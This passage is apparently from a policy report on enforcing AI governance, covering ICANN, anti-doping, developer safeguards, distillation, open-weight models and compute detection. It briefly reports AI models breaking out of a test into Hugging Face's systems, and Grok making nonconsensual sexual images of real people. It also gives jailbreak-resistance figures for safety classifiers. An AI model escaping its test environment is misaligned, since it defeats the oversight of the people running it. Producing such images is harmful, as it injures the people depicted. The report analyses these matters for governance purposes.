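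The effect of a defection also depends on which member leaves. In the original arrangement, if Member 9 leaves first, the others each see eight members complying, which is enough for all of them, so no one else leaves. If Member 5 leaves first, Members 6 to 9 follow, while Members 0 to 4 stay. Each defection causes all the members more hesitant than the one who left to leave too. A governing body that focuses only on its most reluctant members may therefore neglect the greater danger of losing a member everyone had taken for granted.

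Real members do not have fixed thresholds, and they care about who complies as well as how many do. For a developer, one close competitor may matter more than five distant ones. OpenAI came close to publishing a threshold in 2025, when it wrote in its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Governments will follow some rules even if few others do, so default hardly spreads. A government gains nothing by letting private groups make nerve agent, even if a neighbour has failed to outlaw it. The countries without chemical weapons laws have not led others to repeal theirs, and the number with complete laws has kept rising slowly. A limit on how capable a country's AI models may become would be much more fragile, since each government would fear falling behind as soon as another broke it.

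Designers can lower the thresholds by making compliance less of a disadvantage when others cheat, as the Montreal Protocol's fund and trade limits did. National law can do the same for firms. A developer that sells in the EU has to follow the AI Act whether or not its rivals do, so if several members of a consortium are under such a law, they will not leave merely because another member has. Designers can also delay a treaty's entry into force until enough states have joined, so that no state has to comply alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, required 65 ratifications.

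The choice of penalty also matters. If members of a consortium respond to one firm's breach by dropping the same safeguard, they breach the agreement too and speed up its collapse. It would be safer to keep the safeguard and withhold something else, such as certification or access to shared security research.

Members act on what they believe about one another, so a false report that a rival has cheated can start the same chain of events as real cheating, and a hidden breach may leave the arrangement intact until someone discovers it. Trusted inspections help against false reports but also expose real breaches, so a body that sets them up before it has lowered the thresholds or agreed on a penalty could cause the arrangement to collapse.

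## Whether a bound firm can control the people who use its product

A developer can keep every promise it made to a governing body and still fail to change what its customers do. The formula for enforcement reach accounts for this with *c*, the share of forbidden uses that the implementing firms stop. AI companies have policed their users for only a few years, but the systems that govern internet domain names and doping in sport have long passed rules down to individuals by contract.

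### Domain names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system. It has contracts with registries, which each run a family of addresses such as .com or .top, and with registrars, which sell individual names to the public. The buyers have no contract with ICANN, but a registrar can switch off a name that a fraudster has registered for a fake bank, and ICANN can end the registrar's right to sell names.

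For years ICANN had little to enforce. The contract for .top, a family of addresses long associated with abuse, contained no duty to address it, according to ICANN's *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025). Amendments that took effect on 5 April 2024 require registries and registrars to act promptly once they have actionable evidence that someone is using a domain name for phishing, malware or a few related technical harms. The firms had to approve these duties. The GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee through which governments advise ICANN, puts approval at 80% among registries and 94% among registrars.

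The new duties made a difference at .top, where reported abuse fell markedly. ICANN took action against the registry soon after the amendments began, and the registry then built systems to comply and dealt with hundreds of thousands of names. Across the whole market, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations in two years, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary by the registrar NiceNIC. The firm stopped the abuse in about 66% of these cases and disrupted it in another 8%, and the investigations dealt with more than 25,000 names in total. SIDN's *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* reports that the share of abuse reports leading to successful intervention rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024.

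These figures cover only reported abuse. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* instead counted how many newly registered names appeared on security blocklists. Customers registered nearly 85 million names in 2025 in the families of addresses that the study covered, and 8.5 million of them were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. Interisle expects the true share of malicious names to be closer to 20% than 10%. Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN board member, objected on a mailing list that a blocklist entry is only hearsay and that a fair definition would be based on what someone had done with the name. But even if half the entries were wrong, more than four million malicious names would remain.

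Both sets of figures can be right, because Interisle counted the bad names the industry sold, and registrars may have disabled many of them within hours. The amendments require firms to respond to abuse, but a criminal who loses one name can buy another. An ICANN working group is therefore considering a duty to check a customer's other names when one turns out to be abusive, and aims to publish a first report by February 2027. AI developers must similarly choose between judging single requests and judging accounts.

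ICANN's complaints data are a poor measure of how much abuse gets through. From July 2025 to June 2026, ICANN closed about 14,000 abuse complaints, rejected 97% of them as invalid and sent roughly 475 to registrars. One month accounted for 6,000 of the rejections, but the rejection rate was still 95% in the other eleven. A complaint rejected as invalid may still concern a harmful domain, because ICANN checks whether the complaint falls within its contracts, not whether anyone is using the domain for phishing. Its board has acknowledged that its compliance staff can see only their own cases, not the whole market.

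### Doping in sport

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code. International sports federations, Olympic committees and national anti-doping agencies sign it, and athletes accept its rules as a condition of competing. A banned athlete has no equivalent to the Olympics, so exclusion is a far stronger threat to athletes than to chatbot users, who can switch to another chatbot.

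The anti-doping system depends on national agencies and laboratories to test honestly. In Russia, state officials ran a doping programme and the Moscow laboratory hid positive tests. WADA received a copy of the laboratory's database from a whistleblower in 2017. When it retrieved the official version in January 2019, it found that someone had deleted and altered records.

In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS, 2020) ruled that the Russian anti-doping agency, RUSADA, had broken the Code by failing to secure authentic data for WADA. Russian state investigators had kept the laboratory under seal. They had not signed the Code, so WADA had no authority over them and could act only through RUSADA and the other sports bodies that had signed it.

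For two years, Russia could not host the Olympics or world championships, and its flag and anthem were banned from them. The judges also told sports bodies to keep Russia's president, ministers and members of parliament off their boards and away from these events, unless the host country's leader had invited them. Athletes who were not suspended could still compete as neutrals. The judges said they had considered proportionality and the need to encourage the next generation of Russian athletes. The US anti-doping agency's *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on Russia CAS Appeal* called the result a "weak, watered-down outcome". A harsher penalty would have put more pressure on the Russian state, but it would also have kept out athletes who had never doped. An AI developer has a similar problem when it considers cutting off a careless deployer, because the deployer's honest customers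 would lose the service too.

RUSADA did not regain its standing when the two years ended. eNCA's *WADA sends Russian anti-doping agency case to arbitration* describes a second dispute, over Russian sports legislation that WADA had faulted after an audit in September 2022. Russia did not change the law until June 2026 (Balakirev, *Russian anti-doping legislation brought into line with the WADA Code*). In August the sports minister expected RUSADA to be reinstated that autumn (Balakirev, *Degtyarev expects RUSADA's reinstatement in the autumn*, 2026).

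RUSADA's director then said that WADA's experts were unwilling to travel to Russia for an audit because of safety concerns, according to Lenta.ru's *WADA afraid to hold in-person audit of RUSADA in Russia* (2026). *WADA says trust in Russia's anti-doping system remains low* (Ushakova, 2026) reported that in late November WADA's president still described trust in RUSADA as very limited. Exclusion probably helped to get the law changed, but the change took almost four years, and WADA cannot tell from a new law whether the testing is honest.

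WADA can sometimes help get athletes sanctioned even when their national agency has failed. On 27 November 2026 the International Testing Agency (ITA) announced sanctions against four Russian rowers, based on WADA's investigations and the Moscow laboratory's data. The sanctions were possible because the records survived and the athletes could be identified and still had sporting careers. The announcement came almost eight years after WADA retrieved the data. If an AI developer were negligent, a regulator trying to trace a user would need logs that the developer may never have kept.

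### A developer's means of control

A developer that hosts its own model has more direct control over users than ICANN or WADA, since every request passes through its computers. The EU's AI Act largely lets the developer decide how to use that control. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself focuses relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the voluntary Code of Practice calls for extensive measures to prevent it.

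The developer's first means of control is its terms of use, which forbid certain uses and let the company close the account of anyone who breaks them. The terms do not stop a forbidden request by themselves, but a company that has published clear terms can act quickly without having to prove a crime.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return. They also let a developer give customers different levels of access, which is useful because the same request to find flaws in a piece of software may come from its owner or from an attacker. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, gives security professionals who verify their identity fuller use of its models for defensive work, but verification does not establish what they will do with the answers.

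To act on the request itself, developers train a model to decline some requests and may add a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that screens inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that Anthropic had built mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to break the rules from 86% to 4.4%, but it also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by almost 24%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), lowered wrongful refusals to 0.05%, or from 38,000 to 5,000 per 10 million harmless requests, with a small fraction of the computation.

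Such results are encouraging for rules about a narrow range of dangerous knowledge. They are weaker evidence about fraud or harassment, where a forbidden request can look like a request for an ordinary letter. The 4.4% also covers a fixed set of test attempts, and a determined person will try methods the test did not include.

A developer can also limit who gets the model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It found the practical gain in finding flaws unclear.

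Restricting access in this way probably gives a developer its firmest control over users, because it can know every customer and write a contract with each. But the restriction only delays wider access to such capabilities, since competitors catch up, and it also denies the model to defenders who are not on the list. Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the public model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A customer wrongly flagged would get a poorer answer instead of none, so each mistake does less harm and the developer can be more cautious.

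### What developers' reports count

After a customer gains access, the developer can monitor the account and close it. Anthropic reports on its transparency pages that it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The total does not separate people who wanted help with an attack from people who sent spam. About 52,000 people appealed, and 1,700 of them, or about 3%, succeeded. The low success rate may mean that Anthropic makes few mistakes or that it seldom reverses a decision. Many people with a good case may also have opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

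A rising count is also hard to interpret. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. Misuse may have increased, but OpenAI also had many more users, more of its products accepted images, and its detection may have improved.

In an October 2025 threat report, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could see how the group worked because the model ran on its own systems. It closed the accounts and warned the targets, but the group had already broken into a few of the organisations.

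OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a more discouraging case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused, as OpenAI intended. The same user later returned for help editing a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

None of these reports can give the value of *c*, because a developer cannot count misuse it never detects. A developer that stops 950 forbidden uses would publish the same report whether it missed 50, and so stopped 95%, or missed 9,050, and so stopped 9.5%.

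A count made outside the firm would help show how much misuse a developer catches. Suppose that police, investigating crimes for reasons unrelated to the developer's reports, find 40 in which the offender used its model, and the developer had already caught 10 of them. This would suggest that the developer catches about a quarter of the misuse that ends in a police case. Independent testers could also send forbidden requests to the live service and record how many get through, although testers may be more or less skilled than real offenders.

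Regulators often learn only what companies choose to tell them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. *EU AI regulation enters the phase of "substantive enforcement"* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. That incident involved the models' own behaviour. Regulators are even less likely to hear independently about a customer's misuse, because the developer may be the only one who has seen it. The AI Office's new power to demand documents may help.

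### Distillation and foreign customers

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. It is not in itself illegal, and companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build a competitor. This is a hard case for terms of use because the customers who would want to do this have money, skill and a strong commercial motive, and many are outside the reach of American courts.

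In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so according to Anthropic the companies had broken its rules on both who could be a customer and what customers could do.

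The US government later took up the complaint. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies in September of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. One US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

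The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Distillation can be a standard technique and still break a contract if a customer uses false accounts to do it. It is harder to settle how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and hold most of the evidence, while the Chinese developers have an interest in crediting their own engineers.

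Whatever its importance, the episode shows the limits of a contract. Anthropic could close the accounts once it had found them, but it could not take back 16 million answers. To recover damages, it would have to win a lawsuit and then find assets that a court could seize. A government can do more, by threatening a foreign company's access to chips, customers or finance. This is the kind of exclusion that Hathaway and Shapiro describe, with the state adding a penalty that the developer cannot impose.

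### Sexual images without consent

Private terms, public regulation and criminal law all became relevant in early 2026, when users of the social network X made sexual images of real people with Grok, a chatbot from the affiliated company xAI. From late December 2025, users replied to photographs that women had posted and asked Grok to undress the women, and Grok published the results in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so many of the images may have been legal, but Grok clearly produced sexualised images on a large scale.

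The supplier could act faster than anyone else. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Five days later X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

Getting that far took outside pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. The European Commission began formal proceedings later in January. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the AI Act did not yet ban such systems. All of these measures were directed at the companies, and the large number of images on X fell.

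The safeguard was incomplete, however. In tests published in early February, Reuters reporters asked the separate Grok chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the subjects did not consent. The chatbot complied with 45 of the first 55 requests. Grok's public replies, which journalists and regulators could see, had improved more than the chatbot's private ones.

Criminal law can reach the person who asks for the image, but its coverage varies.

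| Law | Whom it binds | Making an image in private | Sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Individuals | A crime, as is asking someone else to make one | A crime under an earlier law |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 | Individuals and online platforms | Not covered | A crime; platforms must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request |
| EU directive on violence against women, 2024 | Individuals, once member states have legislated | States need not make it a crime | States must make it a crime to publish the image if this is likely to cause serious harm |
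| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Suppliers and deployers | Covered only through the supplier's safeguards, if the use is personal | Not covered, if the use is personal |

The British offence of making an image came into force in February 2026, after the worst of the episode. EU states have until June 2027 to implement the directive, and if a state is late, victims cannot use the directive directly against the person who made the image. Even with a complete set of offences, the authorities could not deal with millions of images one at a time. Police have to find the person behind each account, who may live in another country, and a victim may never learn that a private image exists. Prosecution can still punish a persistent abuser whom X has only banned, and the threat of it may deter people who treated the feature as a joke.

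The amended AI Act aims to prevent such images from being made by banning systems that make them. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and, as Gao notes, also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Because it extends to general systems that lack reasonable safeguards, a company in xAI's position can no longer wait for complaints before it acts. Fines for prohibited systems can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban is too recent to judge.

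The ban will probably work best on large companies with European customers and a brand to protect. Many sites that offer only "nudify" tools have no known owner or fixed address. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen such sites in 2024, and about a year later ten had gone offline or stopped serving California. The lawsuit was useful but slow, and the remaining sites could take on the others' customers. The ban also does little to stop someone who runs a published model at home.

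The same date ended a grace period for another duty in the Act, so AI systems that were already on the market in August must now put a machine-readable mark on the images they make. A mark can help a platform find and remove a fake, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues have already seen the image.

### What it costs to police users

A firm that wants more control over its users has to monitor them more closely. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. An automatic filter is less intrusive than an employee who reads the conversation and keeps a file.

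The most difficult decision is when to tell the police. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a user in British Columbia over conversations about violence. Its staff considered alerting the police but decided the case did not meet the company's threshold of an imminent and credible threat. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI later found that the user had opened a second account, and said it would loosen its criteria for reporting.

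With hindsight, OpenAI should have called the police. In Kraakman's terms, it acted as a bouncer when the case needed a whistleblower. But with a lower threshold for reporting users, police will also visit the homes of novelists, people with dark fantasies and teenagers showing off. A governing body that wants developers to report users should set the threshold itself, because a company that decides alone will tend to choose whatever protects it from the latest criticism.

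Mistakes also do more harm as people come to depend on a service. NiceNIC points out that suspending a domain can take down a customer's website, email and payments together. A business whose product relies on an AI model is just as vulnerable if the developer closes its account in error. One remedy is a right of appeal to someone outside the company. A proposal in the domain industry would give registrants a way to challenge such decisions, but ICANN's current working group is working on a different issue. But appeals take staff, and a company that loses money on each one has a reason to keep them short.

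A firm may also be reluctant to turn away paying customers. At least a tenth of the domain names that registrars sold in 2025 ended up on blocklists, so strict checks before sale would threaten a noticeable part of their income. X first responded to the Grok images by limiting the feature to subscribers. Some companies do give up revenue for safety, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview, but that decision also spared it the blame for any attack. Developers have acted especially vigorously against distillation, where the offending customers were training a competitor. A regulator has more reason to check how hard a developer looks for misuse when the victim is a stranger and the customer responsible pays every month.

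## What escapes: open-weight models, modified models and outsiders

A developer can watch its users and close their accounts only while the model runs on computers it controls. Some developers deliberately give up that control by publishing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model. This has benefits for users such as hospitals. A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and no one else can change or withdraw its copy after the hospital has built on it.

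That permanence also makes open-weight models hard to govern. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on downloaded copies, or recall the model. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards. A regulator can order the developer to take down the official copy, but the other copies remain. In the formula for enforcement reach, *c* is therefore close to zero for a determined user of an open-weight model, however conscientious its developer is.

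### What a licence can still do

The developer's only remaining control is the licence, which sets the terms for using and copying the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which allow almost any use, and only 21.2% came with a policy that forbade particular uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that such restrictions were even rarer across the whole site. Of the roughly 650,000 models that stated a licence, 12.1% had one that limited what people could do with the model.

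A written prohibition may not bind anyone. Chae and colleagues explain that a use policy binds downloaders only if they consent or at least get clear notice, and that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the models' documentation nor their licences mention it. When a permissive licence grants broad rights that a separate policy restricts, the licence often prevails. Copyright may not protect the weights either, because it requires a human author, though no court has settled the question.

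Even with a licence that had no legal loopholes, a developer would still have to find the person who broke it. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking whether people follow these licences as "severely lacking". Software can help show that a product contains a licensed model, but it is much worse at showing how someone uses the model.

A dispute in March 2026 shows that enforcing a licence depends on detecting a breach and knowing who is responsible. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to credit Kimi prominently. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, a developer spotted the base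 model's name in a response from Cursor's service within about a day, and Moonshot raised concerns about a breach. The discovery was lucky, and Moonshot could complain to a well-known company. If a fraudster ran Kimi on a private machine, Moonshot would have no such evidence and no identifiable company to contact.

Licence restrictions also get lost as models pass from one developer to the next. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. Many probably did so through carelessness, but the next user still sees no prohibition. The figure covers changes to licences, not to safeguards. Nobody can count the altered copies on private machines, so estimates of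 how widely they circulate are largely guesswork.

### How good the alternative is

Open-weight models matter less to enforcement the further they trail hosted ones in capability. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at roughly 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate because developers can train on public test questions, sometimes by accident.

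In AISI's tests of hacking ability, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in October. The two organisations use different tests, so their results do not show that the gap has widened again.

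Price is no obstacle either. One long simulated attack on a company network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. However, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older of the two Opus models. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models, but Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year.

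Someone refused by a hosted service can turn to an open-weight model that is perhaps half a year behind. An older model is good enough for writing scam messages or making sexual images of a neighbour, so a rule that binds only hosted services will do little to stop determined offenders of this kind.

### When someone who changes a model becomes bound

Many companies download a model and train it further. The EU's AI Act does not say when such a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model, with a provider's duties. In guidelines issued that July, the European Commission (2025) proposed that the company becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models). A rough indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained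 the original.

Regulators measure compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a modifier becomes a provider by using more than 10^25 operations to modify it. If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of a legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original belongs to the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

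The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated large and small models unequally. It also reasoned that the original developer cannot foresee how such a heavy modification will affect the risk. The new provider has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the new provider must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

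The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the test, but Cursor's Composer 2 may be one of them. The technology blog WhyOps quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, or nine times the Commission's limit. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which would put Cursor's share at about 1.7 × 10^25. That share alone would exceed the 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes a systemic risk. However, the executive's figure and Epoch AI's estimate are both rough, and a specialised coding model may not count as general-purpose.

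The test works well enough for a company like Cursor, but it is a poor measure of danger. Compute measures how much work went into a change, not what it did, so a modification that made a model more useful to criminals could fall far below the one-third threshold. A person who modifies a model at home and never supplies it to anyone is not a provider. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out, and the Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

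### Whether to regulate downstream developers directly

The case for binding companies that modify models is that they know what they changed, while the original developer of an open-weight model may never hear of the change and could do nothing about it if it did. A company that sells a modified model also has customers and assets, so a regulator can fine it. If only original developers had duties, a firm could avoid those duties by starting from someone else's model.

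The main objection to regulating modifiers is that there are too many of them. Hugging Face hosts more than 1.6 million models, many of which are small variations on others, and the AI Office's small staff could not examine even one in a hundred. Students and small firms would have to register and complete the paperwork, while anyone who altered a model to commit a crime would not register. Ansari summarises a middle position from Williams and colleagues, who regard downstream developers as an essential part of the chain but would first try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers.

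The objection is convincing against a duty on everyone who modifies a model. It is weaker against a duty on businesses that offer a modified model to the public, particularly if the duty depends on what the model can do rather than on how much compute the change took. Regulators could also bind the services that run modified models for others, because, as Ansari notes, controls on the platform can survive changes to the model. For example, a cloud service can still cut off a customer. Regulators could require websites that distribute models to remove dangerous ones when notified, much as domain registries now have to act on reports of phishing. At present the Commission treats the person who uploads a model, not the website, as its provider. None of these measures would affect a copy on a private computer.

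### Computing power outside control

An international agreement might control chips to try to stop anyone from training dangerous models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime, and it divides the work into three tasks.

| Task | What success requires | What happens as violations need less compute |
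|---|---|---|
| Prevent uncontrolled acquisition | Every new AI chip goes to a monitored facility | Mostly still works, because very few companies can make the chips |
| Detect capacity outside control | Inspectors find every existing facility above the limit | Fails first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings |
| Prevent escape from control | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | Still works, but costs more because more facilities need monitoring |

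A policy's "enforcement breaking point" is the level of compute at which it stops being effective. For satellite surveillance, that level is around 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

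Sales records can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If an agreement also required every new chip to be tracked, inspectors would only have to find hidden chips once, when it began.

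The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But detection is harder when a state deliberately hides a facility, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether governments would admit inspectors, how the United States and China would check each other, or what would happen after someone found a violation. Governments' record of carrying out treaties suggests that an agreement could fail on these points well before it reached a technical limit.

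Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus mainly on preventing escape, meaning watching facilities already under control. A governing body can easily make the same mistake with firms by adding more duties for its members while the enforcement gap grows elsewhere.

### When less compute is enough

Detection becomes harder over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, then in two years it will take

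10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24.

If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer today would need about 32,000 of them running for 90 days. Two years later, it would need about 900. A satellite could probably find the larger facility but not the smaller one.

The fall in compute also undermines laws that apply only above a fixed threshold. Chae and colleagues cite California's law on frontier models, which sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. In this example, a company could train an equally dangerous model in two years with less than 3% of that compute and have no obligations under the law. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring many smaller developers under a body designed to supervise a few large firms.

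The European Commission must adjust its threshold when technology requires it and can add individual models to the systemic-risk class. But the Act reserves that class for models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to single out the leading models, but controlling a particular dangerous ability requires the threshold to fall.

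Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Epoch AI's estimates imply that training Kimi took less than a tenth as much compute, and that Kimi falls below the EU's compute threshold while GPT-5 is far above it. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and distillation from stronger models may explain part of Kimi's efficiency.

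The projection depends most on the assumed rate of progress. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use an older estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, the ability would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years. That is slightly above the EU's threshold, but the roughly 3,600 chips required would already be hard to detect from space. They add that progress could speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

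The sixfold figure also describes performance across many tests, so a particular dangerous ability might improve more slowly, for instance if it depends on scarce data. Outsiders have to learn the new methods too, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret. On the other hand, the calculation counts only training compute, and a model can also do better if it uses more compute on each answer. Ansari points out that existing thresholds ignore this.

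### Firms and states that never join

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities are all American. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, among the strongest open-weight models of 2026, come from Chinese companies that did not sign. The pledge therefore does not cover the developers whose models a user is most likely to try after a signatory's model refuses a request. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open-source models either.

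A law that applies to everything sold in a market is harder to avoid. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, as PPC Land reported, but the AI Act still applies to the company. In its guidelines, the Commission warns that companies that haven't signed the code may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

A developer can stay outside the Act if its distribution terms clearly exclude the EU. Another company that then builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the model's provider. This closes the legal gap but places the duties on a business that did not train the model and may understand it poorly. If a European ignores the exclusion and downloads the model for private use, the Act probably binds nobody.

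Rules tied to a territory give companies a reason to leave it. Ansari observes that a customer refused by one cloud provider can go to a less regulated country or divide the work among several providers, and that checks by cloud firms do not cover computers a company owns. This is an argument about incentives, and there is little evidence of how often companies move. Changing cloud providers is fairly easy, but moving a whole laboratory means persuading staff to go and finding enough electricity and chips. A company that still wants European or American customers would also remain under those markets' rules.

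Control over the chip supply gives members their best leverage over states that refuse to join. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Members could refuse to supply outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol's members refused to trade CFCs with non-members. The US rule on remote access already applies to chips in third countries. This leverage will weaken as China and others learn to make comparable chips. It is also useless against a model already public, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

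### Buying time

Supporters of partial coverage reply that an arrangement can be useful without being complete. The most capable models are expensive to train, and companies can recover the cost more easily by selling access than by giving the weights away. Even companies known for open-weight models don't release the weights of some of their best models. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the developer's interface. If this continues, a body that binds the leading developers can control new abilities for some months before they appear in open-weight models. AISI describes this gap as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare, which Project Glasswing was also meant to provide.

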